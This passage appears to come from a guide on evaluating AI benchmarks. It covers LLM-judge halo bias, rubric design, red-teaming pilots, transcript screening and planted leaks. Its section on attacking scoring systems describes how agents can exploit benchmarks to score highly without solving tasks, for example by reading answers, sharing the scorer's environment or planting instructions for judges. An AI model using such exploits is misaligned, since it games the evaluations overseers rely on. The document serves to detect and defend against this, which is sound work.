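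halo ratio = sentinel's score / mean score of genuine outputs

The judge gave the sentinel 10 points and the genuine outputs an average of 14.0, a ratio of 0.714. This exceeds 0.70, the threshold İşcan set in advance for declaring a halo.

When the same judge scored outputs repeatedly, its intraclass correlation was 0.959, which means that nearly all the variation in scores came from differences between the outputs. This consistency doesn't show whether the judge has a halo effect, because a judge that gives empty labels 10 points every time is perfectly consistent. Agreement among three Claude models was much lower, at 0.544 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. İşcan therefore treats the judge's scores as exploratory.

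The halo verdict is fragile. If the sentinel had scored one point lower, its ratio would have been 0.643, well below the threshold. A slightly higher average for the genuine outputs would also have changed the verdict, since the ratio falls to 0.70 at an average of about 14.3. The actual average of 14.0 comes from 28 scores with a standard deviation of 1.47. Its 95% interval would be about 13.4 to 14.6 if the scores were independent, but it is probably wider because they all come from the same three cases.

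A comparison with the task-only condition is more convincing. The sentinel, which contained no program, scored 10, while genuine answers in the task-only condition averaged 4.62. The sentinel also scored slightly above the labels-only average of 9.11. Neither comparison depends on the threshold, but both rely on a single sentinel score.

The judge may have given some of the sentinel's 10 points for its orderly layout rather than its Popperian words. A second sentinel with neutral headings, such as "Plan" and "Checks", would help separate the two effects. Authors should also publish the sentinel's raw score, because the ratio falls when the genuine outputs improve, even if the judge gives empty labels the same credit as before.

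### What the unit tests leave open

The stronger model, Claude, had almost no room to improve on the unit tests because it failed only eight of the 163 problems when given the task alone. İşcan had predicted that the full prompt would raise the share of problems solved by at least 5 percentage points, which is just over eight problems, so even a perfect score would have missed the target. İşcan accepts that this limits the result and doesn't claim that the prompt has no effect.

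The small model had plenty of room to improve. The full Popperian prompt and the labels alone each raised its success rate by 22 points, and the placebo raised it by 19.5. The difference between the full prompt and the labels alone was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −6.1 to +6.1 points, so the procedure could still have a moderate effect in either direction. The full prompt scored 2.4 points higher than the placebo, with an interval of −4.3 to +9.2.

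These figures count a problem as solved if any of eight programs passes, but a user usually receives one program and may have no tests for choosing among several. In a single attempt, the small model solved 5.5% of the problems with the task alone and 37.2% with the full prompt. İşcan didn't collect single-attempt results for the labels or the placebo, so we don't know whether they would have helped as much. İşcan also had the small model grade its own eight programs with the Popperian rubric. The program it preferred passed 25.6% of the time, about the same as a random choice.

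The large gain over prompting with the task alone might come partly from formatting. The harness can run a reply only if it can extract a function from it, and the prompts with Popperian headings also specify how to present the output. İşcan plans to publish a breakdown of the failures, which would show how many were extraction errors.

The main comparison also doesn't isolate vocabulary, as İşcan states. The full prompt and the labels-only prompt both contain Popperian terms, but they differ in the procedure, the severity formula, the number of instructions and the length. Their equal results suggest that the extra content didn't make the code measurably better, but don't show how many points the judge gives for the terms. Comparing the labels-only prompt with the task alone doesn't show this either, because the labels add structure as well as words. A judge's score for the placebo would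 have helped, but the paper doesn't give one.

### Separating the terms from the procedure

İşcan lists several experiments that could isolate vocabulary, including one that describes the same procedure in ordinary language and one that keeps the terms but removes the procedure. Together with a condition that has both and one that has neither, these form a two-by-two design. Suppose the edge-first team creates all four kinds of review and a judge gives them these average scores out of 20 (the numbers are invented):

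| | Inputs not traced | Inputs traced |
|---|---|---|
| Without the framework's terms | 4 | 10 |
| With the framework's terms | 9 | 15 |

Using the terms adds 5 points whether or not the reviewer traces the inputs (9 − 4 and 15 − 10). Tracing the inputs adds 6 points whether or not the reviewer uses the terms. Comparing only reviews that do both with reviews that do neither would show an 11-point gain, nearly half of which comes from vocabulary.

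The halo ratio would miss this bias. If we treat the review that uses the framework's terms but does no tracing as the sentinel, the ratio is 9/15 = 0.60, below İşcan's threshold. Yet that review scores almost as high as one that traces the inputs and describes them in plain words.

The team can then estimate how much vocabulary distorts its main experiment. Suppose half the reviews in each arm trace the inputs, but 90% of the treatment's reviews use the terms and only 10% of the control's do. The arms are equal in substance, but their scores differ by (0.90 − 0.10) × 5 = 4 points:

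- treatment: 4 + 0.50 × 6 + 0.90 × 5 = 11.5
- control: 4 + 0.50 × 6 + 0.10 × 5 = 7.5

If only 30% of the control's reviews trace the inputs, the control scores 6.3 and the gap grows to 5.2 points. The method actually contributes 1.2 of these points.

This calculation assumes that the terms add the same number of points with or without tracing. If reviews with both features scored 18 instead of 15, the terms would add 5 points without tracing and 8 with it. The team then couldn't subtract a fixed amount per term and would need to know how often the terms and the tracing occur together in each arm.

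To measure the judge's bias, the team should also take finished reviews and change only their wording, which is a cleaner test than varying the prompts. A model may not use the terms in its prompt, and removing them may change how it does the review. For example, "I enumerated the edge inputs: 99.99, 100 and 100.01" becomes "I tried order values of 99.99, 100 and 100.01". Someone who doesn't see the judge's scores should check that both versions report the same values, steps and defect. With 40 such pairs, and a standard deviation of 4 points in the difference between versions, the team could estimate how much the terms change the score to within about 1.3 points either way.

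### Does the verdict follow the criterion?

A judge that only matches words might give the same verdict when a criterion's meaning is reversed. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on HealthBench, whose criteria come from clinicians. They first trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was 80 to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 50% for chance.

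This result may simply reflect that some criteria are harder to meet than others. A teacher can often predict which exam questions a class will get wrong without reading any papers. To account for this, Bagaria and colleagues also reversed the criteria and kept the answers the same. The table shows how a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B responded to about 1,000 answers from each of two models.

| Judge's response | Gemma's answers | LLaMA's answers |
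|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Neither the criterion nor its reverse met | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Both the criterion and its reverse met | 0.8% | 3.1% |

When the judge failed to reverse its verdict, it usually rejected both the original criterion and the reversed one. We wouldn't expect that from a judge that gives generous credit for matching words. Some of these double rejections may even be correct. An answer that mentions no dose, for example, fails both "names the correct dose" and "names an incorrect dose". Only a strict negation, such as "does not name the correct dose", must be true whenever the original is false. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but even a perfect judge might have reversed its verdict in well under 100% of cases.

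Another experiment kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. For each criterion, a language model wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and did the reverse in 17.8%. The counts imply that the judge passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it.

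The judge performed poorly, even if some answers didn't turn out as intended. Bagaria and colleagues say that limited model capacity doesn't explain this, but they tested only one judge, a small model from 2024, so their figures can't be applied to stronger judges. Their method can still be used to test stronger ones. The edge-first team could ask its judge whether a review traces the inputs and, separately, whether it fails to trace them. If the judge answers yes to both, it isn't basing its verdict on what the criterion means.

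Another check compares the judge's overall verdict with its scores on the individual criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the share of the verdict that these scores explain schematic adherence. They fit a regression in which *o* is the overall verdict, *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the criterion scores, and *ε* is the part the regression doesn't explain:

*o* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*f*₁ + … + *β*ₖ*f*ₖ + *ε*

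A second regression also includes squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines the criteria in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two regressions' *R*² values, where *R*² is the share of the variation in verdicts that a regression explains.

Feuer and colleagues applied this to Arena-Hard Auto, which compares chatbots' answers to 500 difficult questions. The judges scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The criterion scores failed to explain 26.2% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, 44.6% in GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and between 71% and 90% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's.

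The unexplained part isn't necessarily bias. Each judge was told to consider how much the criteria matter for the question at hand. A judge that weighs safety heavily for a medical question and lightly for a poem is following these instructions, but a regression that uses the same weights for every question will leave some of that variation unexplained.

A judge can also have high adherence and be biased toward a framework's vocabulary. If the framework's terms raise every criterion score by a point and the overall verdict rises with them, the scores still explain the verdict perfectly. Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, which suggests that the judges based all five scores on one general impression. The correlations may also arise partly because better chatbots are better on several criteria at once.

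### When terminology belongs in the score

A judge is sometimes right to reward a framework's terms, because using the right term can be part of applying the method faithfully. In law, a void contract never had any effect, while a voidable one stands until a party cancels it. An answer that says only that the contract "doesn't count" misses this distinction, which could decide the case. In medicine, a doctor who confuses hypertension with hypotension has made a dangerous error.

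Legal marking schemes often deal with this by scoring language separately. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, has a judge score terminology as one of ten dimensions. Others include the correct result, the legal basis and subsumption (applying a rule to the facts of the case). *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) uses the official criteria of a Polish exam for appeal board members, in which vocabulary is one of eight criteria and is worth at most 2 points.

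Scoring terminology as a separate criterion limits how many points it can add to the total and shows readers how many it added. If the edge-first team gave terminology 2 of its 20 points, arms that use the terms in 90% and 10% of answers would differ by at most 1.6 points because of terminology, compared with 4 in the earlier example. Readers who care only about the defects could leave out the terminology score.

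*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows that a total score can obscure differences between criteria even when people do the grading. Three readers graded 24 Korean essays by language models and six by students on 16 criteria. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher out of 100, but spelling norms and a suitable register accounted for 44.7% of that gap. The students' essays scored higher on creativity of content, although the readers agreed poorly on that criterion. Six student essays are too few to support broad conclusions about students, but the results show why a benchmark should report the score for each criterion as well as the total.

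Separate criteria don't help if the judge's general impression affects all of them, as it may have in the study by Feuer and colleagues. The sentinel can test for this too. An edge-first sentinel that uses the right terms without tracing anything may deserve both terminology points, but it should get no points for tracing. If the judge gives it any, the team has to rewrite the tracing criterion.

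A rubric can describe what a reviewer must do without using the framework's name for it. *PersonalPlan* (2026), which evaluates plans for programming lessons, gives its judges concrete descriptions of the behavior that earns a 5, a 3 or a 1, because vague rubrics make judges more sensitive to long answers and to keywords. The edge-first team could replace "enumerates the edge inputs" with "lists at least three specific order values at or next to 100 euros and gives the price the new code charges for each". A review that only claims to have enumerated the inputs would fail this criterion.

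A team that knows which attempts succeeded can also derive the rubric from those outcomes. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to revise a rubric repeatedly until the judge's verdicts better match whether agents completed their tasks. On τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, the new rubric reduced the share of failed attempts that the judge passed from 17.3% to 11.5%. This is a reduction of a third, or three attempts, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference. The approach also needs reliable outcomes, which are hardest to get for the parts of a method that only a judge can assess.

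Telling the judge to be suspicious of jargon is riskier. *PReMISE* (2026) includes a checklist for recognising answers that exploit a rubric. Its warning signs include academic or corporate language wildly out of proportion to a simple question, and formal frameworks where none is needed. These warnings are sensible for a general chatbot, but in a benchmark of a framework the prompt may require formal headings, and the judge could then penalise the treatment answers for following the prompt.

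### Faithful answers in plain words

A team that tests only for undeserved credit may end up with a judge that is too strict. Suppose the edge-first team changes the rubric until the average scores look like this (again with invented numbers):

| Review | Original judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Terms without tracing (the sentinel) | 9 | 2 |
| Tracing in plain words | 10 | 5 |
| Tracing with the terms | 15 | 15 |

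With the stricter judge, the halo ratio improves from 0.60 to 0.13, but the penalty for tracing the inputs in plain words doubles from 5 points to 10. The judge now gives substantial credit only when a review has both the substance and the expected words. This could make the treatment look better than before, because the control's prompt doesn't contain those words.

The team therefore also needs reviews that follow the method without naming it. It can ask experienced reviewers to trace the inputs and write up their work in their own words, or it can reword reviews from the treatment arm. People who know the method should confirm that each review deserves full marks for substance before the judge scores it. A plain review should then score about the same as one with the framework's terms on the criteria for tracing and finding the defect. If terminology has its own criterion, the plain review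 may lose points only on that criterion.

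## What does red-teaming a pilot involve, and what does it find?

In pilot red-teaming, the authors give reviewers a trial run of the benchmark and ask them either to score well without the skill it is meant to measure or to show that the result has another cause. This can also expose faults the authors did not suspect, which the tests described so far are not designed to find. A leak-scanning script finds only the answers on its list, and a sentinel reveals only whether the judge gives credit for the terms it contains. The authors fix the faults that reviewers find and then freeze the benchmark, after which any change to the items, rubric, judge or analysis requires a new version.

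### The procedure

The edge-first team could proceed in six steps:

1. Run a small pilot. The team draws about 60 items at random from its pool, runs both arms and keeps every transcript, the full record of a model's messages and actions.
2. Ask people who didn't write the items to break the result. They receive the prompts, fixtures, rubric, transcripts and scores. They can start with cheap attacks, such as an agent that does nothing, a prompt scan like Canedo's and a sentinel for the judge, and then look for other explanations of the gap between the arms.
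3. Read the transcripts, including those of successful attempts, because a leak usually produces a success.
4. Repair the cause of each fault and repeat the attack that exposed it.
5. Rerun the benchmark on new items. If the reviewers find further faults, the team repairs those and draws new items again.
6. Freeze the benchmark, record its contents and the planned analysis, and only then run the final evaluation.

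Repairs need care because they can easily remove a symptom and leave the cause. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed proposed repairs to a benchmark of command-line tasks. Some clarified the task or corrected the reference solution, but others only loosened a text pattern in the tests.

The pilot items shouldn't count in the final score, because the team has adjusted the benchmark to them. Suppose it tries five wordings of the rubric on the pilot and keeps the one that best separates the arms. If the method has no effect and each wording has an independent 5% chance of producing a significant difference, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The real figure would be lower because all five wordings score the same reviews, but it would still be above 5%. When the chosen wording is used on new items, the chance is 5% again. The team can keep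 the pilot items to check that later versions haven't brought back an old fault.

### A pilot that failed its review

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) reports a failed pilot along with the study that replaced it. The system under test is an AI agent that examines a practice application and reports the faults it finds. A second model, the verifier, checks each finding before it enters the report. The pilot compared the full system with four versions that each lacked a different component, one of which lacked the verifier. Each of the five versions ran three times. The main outcome was precision, the share of reported findings that are real.

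The pilot's write-up called its headline comparison "clean". Moutesidis then had a language model review the pilot, with instructions to break the result rather than polish it. The review invalidated the main claims on four grounds:

- The scoring was circular. The supposedly expert verdicts came from a keyword classifier written to fit the titles of findings in these same 15 runs, and it marked everything it didn't recognise as false. In 7 of the 15 runs, it rejected a finding that the system's own log treated as real.
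- The result depended on how the evidence was packaged for scoring. After a correction to the packaging, the full system went from the worst arm to the best, while the verdicts for the arm without the verifier stayed the same.
- The separation between the arms was no better than chance. Every run of the full system had scored above every run without the verifier. With three runs per arm, chance alone separates two arms completely in 2 of 20 possible orders, or one time in ten. Five arms make ten pairs, so one complete separation is what we would expect if no component had any effect, and the pilot had exactly one.
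- The prompt for one of the other arms told the model that it was reproducing "a controlled arm" of an experiment, which could have changed its behavior.

The packaging correction was probably right. The earlier version showed the scorer only a summary of each finding, so it rejected findings whose proof was stored elsewhere. But Moutesidis changed the scoring after seeing the results, so the same 15 runs couldn't confirm that the correction worked. The review also found that a safety count of zero in 15 runs included one run with no measurement.

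Anyone with the materials can check these objections against the classifier's rules, the prompt and the count of possible orders. The case for discarding the study therefore doesn't rest on a language model's opinion, which would be weak grounds. The review may have missed other faults, and the paper doesn't measure how many.

Moutesidis used none of the pilot's precision figures as evidence and pre-registered a new study, recording its design and analysis before collecting data. The study compared only two arms, with and without the verifier, with ten runs of each in a random order fixed in advance. Every run started fresh, whereas the pilot had carried information over from one run to the next. Neither arm's prompt mentioned an experiment. A new model session scored the findings using a guide fixed beforehand, without seeing which arm they came from. The plan also specified the outcomes,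 the statistical tests and the only acceptable reasons for excluding a run.

The new study's primary result was that the full system rejected a median of 2 findings per run before the report, compared with 0 without the verifier (p = 0.00003). The design nearly guarantees this difference, because the verifier does most of the rejecting. The difference in precision is more informative. Median precision was 0.471 with the verifier and 0.353 without it (p = 0.0087). The new design fixed the pilot's known faults, but the precision scores may still be circular, because the scorer belonged to the same model family as the agent and the planned human check had not yet taken place.

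### Reading transcripts

Moutesidis had 15 runs to examine, but a benchmark pilot can produce hundreds. If an agent uses a shortcut in 1% of runs, someone who reads 20 random transcripts has an 18% chance of seeing it. CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, therefore uses language models to screen transcripts and has people check what the models flag.

It began with reviewer models that had simple, deliberately overbroad instructions, such as to flag every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then sorted the real cases from the false alarms and refined the criteria. This order makes sense because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a transcript that the model did not flag.

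CAISI learned several practical lessons:

- Reviewer models need to be told whether the attempt succeeded, since they had trouble working this out from the transcript.
- They recognised unintended solutions much more reliably when they received the intended one.
- They worked best with concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore.
- Combining several models evened out their individual mistakes, and cases where they disagreed showed which rules were unclear.
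- Each flag should give the message number, so that a person can find the passage quickly, and the evaluator should store the person's verdict to test later versions of the reviewer.

The reviewer models also raised fewer false alarms after CAISI corrected unclear task rules. One old prompt prohibited looking up additional details, although CAISI's staff considered it reasonable for a model to download and inspect the software's source code. The edge-first team should likewise decide before the review whether a model may read the repository's log. Otherwise, reviewers will disagree about whether reading it is a leak or good practice.

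### Release gates and false alarms

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, made the leakage check a formal condition of release. Their benchmark tests whether a language model can build an AI agent for a business. The model has to interview a simulated customer to learn the requirements, and the finished agent then works on cases that the model hasn't seen. Each of the seven tasks must pass four gates before anyone, human or AI, makes a scored attempt:

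| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R1 | A program scans a trial run for leaks, and a person reads the record |
| R2 | The authors have closed every leak reported at R1 |
| R3 | The model doesn't recognise the public benchmark from which a task may come |
| R4 | No file available at the start gives away what the model should learn from the customer |

The program searches the files, the model's messages and the event log for suspicious strings. Srivastava and colleagues deliberately made it oversensitive, and it produced 348 hits across the seven tasks. People read each hit in context and found no real leaks. False alarms included the phrase "ground truth", which models used for test cases they had invented.

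These figures measure false alarms. They don't show how many leaks the program would miss, since a scanner that recognised only the phrase "ground truth" could produce similar figures.

The design of the AppSci-Bench harness is another reason to think that leaks are rare. The harness stops the model's container before it starts the environment that holds the evaluation data. The model receives a task description containing only approved fields, and the run aborts if a final scan finds a forbidden marker in it. This isolation is better evidence than the 348 dismissed hits, although it doesn't rule out a leak in the approved fields.

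### Planting leaks on purpose

An author can estimate how many leaks a check misses by planting some and counting the ones it doesn't find. The edge-first team could make a separate copy of 20 pilot items and plant one leak in each. Some would be obvious, such as the repair copied into the log, and others subtler, such as a pricing rule with a worked example at exactly 100 euros. If the check finds all 20, the team can be 95% confident that the check detects at least 86% of leaks of these kinds (0.05^(1/20) = 0.86). The estimate doesn't apply to kinds of leak that nobody thought of planting.

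Planted faults have to look like real ones. *CatchBench* (2026), which plants errors in records of coding agents' work, requires that each error match a documented type of failure and that people confirm a sample of the errors. It also tests whether a simple detector can find the altered records from traces of the alteration alone. If the edge-first team gave every planted log entry the same date, a scanner could find them all by date without recognising any answers.

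The number of planted faults matters too. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), language models audited records that each contained two planted faults. Depending on the setting, they reported exactly one of the two in 62–100% of tasks and both in 0–33%. But the prompts told them there was only one fault, so the result may reflect the instructions as much as poor detection. A team should therefore vary the number of leaks per item, include items with none, and avoid hinting at the number. Someone should also check the list of planted faults, because the study found an error in its own answer key.

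Software developers use a similar technique called mutation testing. A program makes small changes to correct code, and the developers count how many of the altered versions fail the tests. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) used it to check the tests in a benchmark of 185 Python tasks. The full tests caught 82.6% of 4,008 altered programs, and the hidden tests that determine the score caught 74.8%. Both figures are lower bounds because some changes may not have affected the program's behavior.

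Planted faults are a better test of an auditor than faults that an audit happened to find. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tests an automated auditor on 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors had confirmed. Auditing first revealed these defects, so the list probably overrepresents the kinds that auditors notice, and the paper acknowledges that others may remain.

### How many items does a pilot need?

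Suppose a share *l* of all items leak. A random pilot of *n* items contains no leaked item with probability (1 − *l*)ⁿ, so the chance of including at least one is

1 − (1 − *l*)ⁿ

If 5% of items leak, the team needs to pilot at least 59 items to have a 95% chance of finding a leak. This assumes that the check detects every leak in the pilot. If it detects only half, the effective rate is 2.5%, and the team needs 119 items for the same chance.

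| Share of items that leak | Items needed if the check finds every leak | Items needed if it finds half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 32% | 8 | 18 |

The rate in the last row is close to the rate at which Yang and colleagues found file names from the accepted repair in SWE-bench issues. A pilot of eight items would probably have revealed that pattern, but rare leaks need a much larger sample. The formula assumes a large pool. If the pool has only 200 items and ten of them leak, a sample of 51 is enough.

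If a pilot of 59 items finds no leaks, we can rule out leak rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, but the benchmark may still have some leaks. By the earlier formula for inflation, *l*(1 − *c*), a 5% leak rate would add 3 points to the score of a model that solves 40% of the items without leaks. Those 3 points could account for the whole difference between arms that are 3 points apart, but would matter little if the arms were 20 points apart.

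The pilot items have to be a random sample. Authors tend to pilot the items they wrote first or know best, and these may not have the same faults as the rest. The calculation also covers only faults in individual items. Scanning the text of the whole benchmark for known answers takes little compute, so the team should use the sample for checks that need a person.

### Attacking the scoring system

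Some faults affect every item, and a pilot of any size can reveal them if someone looks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that searches for such faults automatically. A coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw and tries to write an exploit that earns a high score without solving any tasks. The exploit must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model being tested.

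Some of the eight patterns give the agent too much access. It may share an environment with the scorer, be able to read the answers, or have permissions it doesn't need. Others are flaws in the scorer, which may trust or execute material the agent controls, compare text too loosely, or check something other than success. A judge may also follow instructions in the answer it is grading.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and the ones that affected every task produced the high scores. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is.

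These results show what an agent could do, but not whether agents did it in published runs. BenchJack also checks for judges that follow planted instructions, but not for judges that favor a framework's terms or their own model family.

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent repair the flaws. After one round, almost all the original exploits failed, but BenchJack often found new ones when it searched again. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Repeating the attack and repair on these four cut the share to below 10% within three rounds, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The other benchmarks had more basic problems, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process, which small repairs couldn't fix.

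A team that only repeats the old attack after a repair can therefore be falsely reassured, so reviewers need a chance to adapt to the repaired version. The zeros mean only that this attacker found no further exploit. Another attacker might find one, since the attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code.

### What to freeze and record

When new attacks on new items no longer reveal serious faults, the team freezes the benchmark. The record should be complete enough for someone else to repeat the evaluation:

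| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Items | Every prompt, fixture and answer key, with a version number |
| Rubric | The exact criteria, point values and examples |
| Judge | The exact model version, its prompt and its settings |
| Harness | The software version, tools, internet access, and time and token limits |
| Analysis | The main outcome, statistical test, number of runs, planned comparisons and rules for excluding runs |

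Details that seem minor can change a result. Buchanan and colleagues found a 20-point gap between two harnesses that both ran GPT-5.4, and it disappeared when they extended the time limit. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5. A team that recorded only the model and the items could not explain such differences. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it offline. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from the others' published transcripts.

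Moutesidis's study shows how hard it is to record everything. It did not record the exact version of the model that scored precision, so nobody can fully reproduce those verdicts. The fixed list of known faults in the practice application also counted one fault twice. Moutesidis kept the planned analysis and reported the corrected figures beside it. The correction lowered the share of listed faults found from 0.25 to 0.21 with the verifier and from 0.20 to 0.16 without it.

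A team should be able to change a dangerous or broken procedure after a freeze, but it should make every change visible. After run 11 of 20, Moutesidis added the same safety sentence to both prompts, listed this as one of six departures from the plan, and checked that the main result had the same direction before and after the change. An edge-first team that finds a leaked answer after the freeze can similarly publish the original score, the corrected score and the reason for the difference.

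### Faults that survive a pilot

Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark of 89 command-line tasks that Buchanan and colleagues studied, went through unusually thorough checks before its release. jonathanpgabor reports in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, or about 270 hours in total. The developers also had an adversarial agent try to cheat on every task.

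These checks still missed faults. jonathanpgabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well each task's tests covered its instructions, then looked at the 15 tasks with low ratings. Two were false alarms, three required expertise the blogger lacked, and ten appeared to have real problems. One of the ten leaked its answer. The agent was supposed to recover lost changes to a website, but a folder it could access already contained the finished files, and the tests checked only whether the right files were in place. The blogger disclosed a research fellowship at Fulcrum, which makes an auditing tool, but readers can check this example themselves.

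Claude Opus 4.5 didn't exist when the developers built the benchmark. A stronger model can find faults that earlier reviewers missed. As an agent, it can also find shortcuts that the pilot's agents never tried, or it may solve a task correctly in a way that the tests don't accept. Adding items to the pilot wouldn't reveal these problems if every model in it were too weak to cause them.

Other faults appear only after the pilot. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. Of those, 43% had broken because something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website. They tested 19 agents on both versions. The rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.958, but some agents moved by up to three places, and the largest gain in score was more than 10 points.

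Buchanan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need continuous checking, like other software. This is compatible with a freeze if each repair produces a new numbered version. However, a benchmark maintainer who commented on jonathanpgabor's post pointed out that rerunning old models is slow, that companies withdraw some of them, and that constant changes defeat the purpose of a fixed comparison. The post suggests rerunning only the tasks that changed, which would reduce the work but wouldn't help with withdrawn models.

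Models can do some of the reviewing. The audit workflow that Buchanan and colleagues used had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4% when compared with the final repairs. These figures fit 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which were among the 28 repaired. People would then have to dismiss 15 false alarms and find the other eight faults some other way. The workflow also helped select the repairs, so its recall on an unfamiliar benchmark could well be lower.

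Reviewers may share the authors' assumptions. The edge-first team might all believe that a good review lists its inputs before naming a defect, and so not notice that the rubric penalises an expert who works in another order. Model reviewers can have the same problem. Auditors based on Claude and GPT models agreed well on the faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (0.80 after correction for chance), but Buchanan and colleagues stress that this shows consistency, not correctness. The team could include a reviewer who doubts the method, or an experienced programmer who has never used it.

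Repairs can also fit the pilot's models too closely. If one model misreads an instruction, the team may reword it until that model succeeds, which gives that model an advantage over others. Buchanan and colleagues followed a rule that reduces this risk. Under it, tests should accept any solution that satisfies the task as written, and if a repair makes a task easier or harder, the team records the change instead of adjusting the task until the old success rate returns. A team can also leave one model out of the pilot and use it only for the rerun on new items.

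### Does red-teaming make benchmarks better?

No published study appears to compare benchmarks built with and without a red-teamed pilot. The nearest evidence is Siddeeq and colleagues' comparison of the grading in *CodeAssay* before and after an adversarial audit. One of them, who hadn't written the tasks, attacked the reference solutions and wrote incorrect programs to see whether they passed the tests. Of the 138 tasks with detailed records, 87 had at least one defect. In 59 tasks, the auditor wrote an incorrect solution that passed.

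Siddeeq and colleagues then graded the same 1,890 stored programs with the old and the new tests. The verdict changed for 170 programs (9.0%). Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the average score rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%. But the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

This comparison isolates the effect on grading, because the programs stayed the same. It doesn't measure any effect on how models solve the tasks, since the models had written all the programs from the corrected descriptions. The errors that the audit demonstrated make it likely that the benchmark improved, but the wider gap doesn't prove it. The same team wrote the tasks, audited them and decided which verdicts were right.

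In a more direct test, researchers would randomly split a pool of draft items, red-team one half, and ask outside experts to look for faults in both halves without telling them which half had been red-teamed. To detect a fall in the share of faulty items from 30% to 15% with 80% power, they would need about 120 items in each half, which is more than the 89 tasks in all of Terminal-Bench 2.0.
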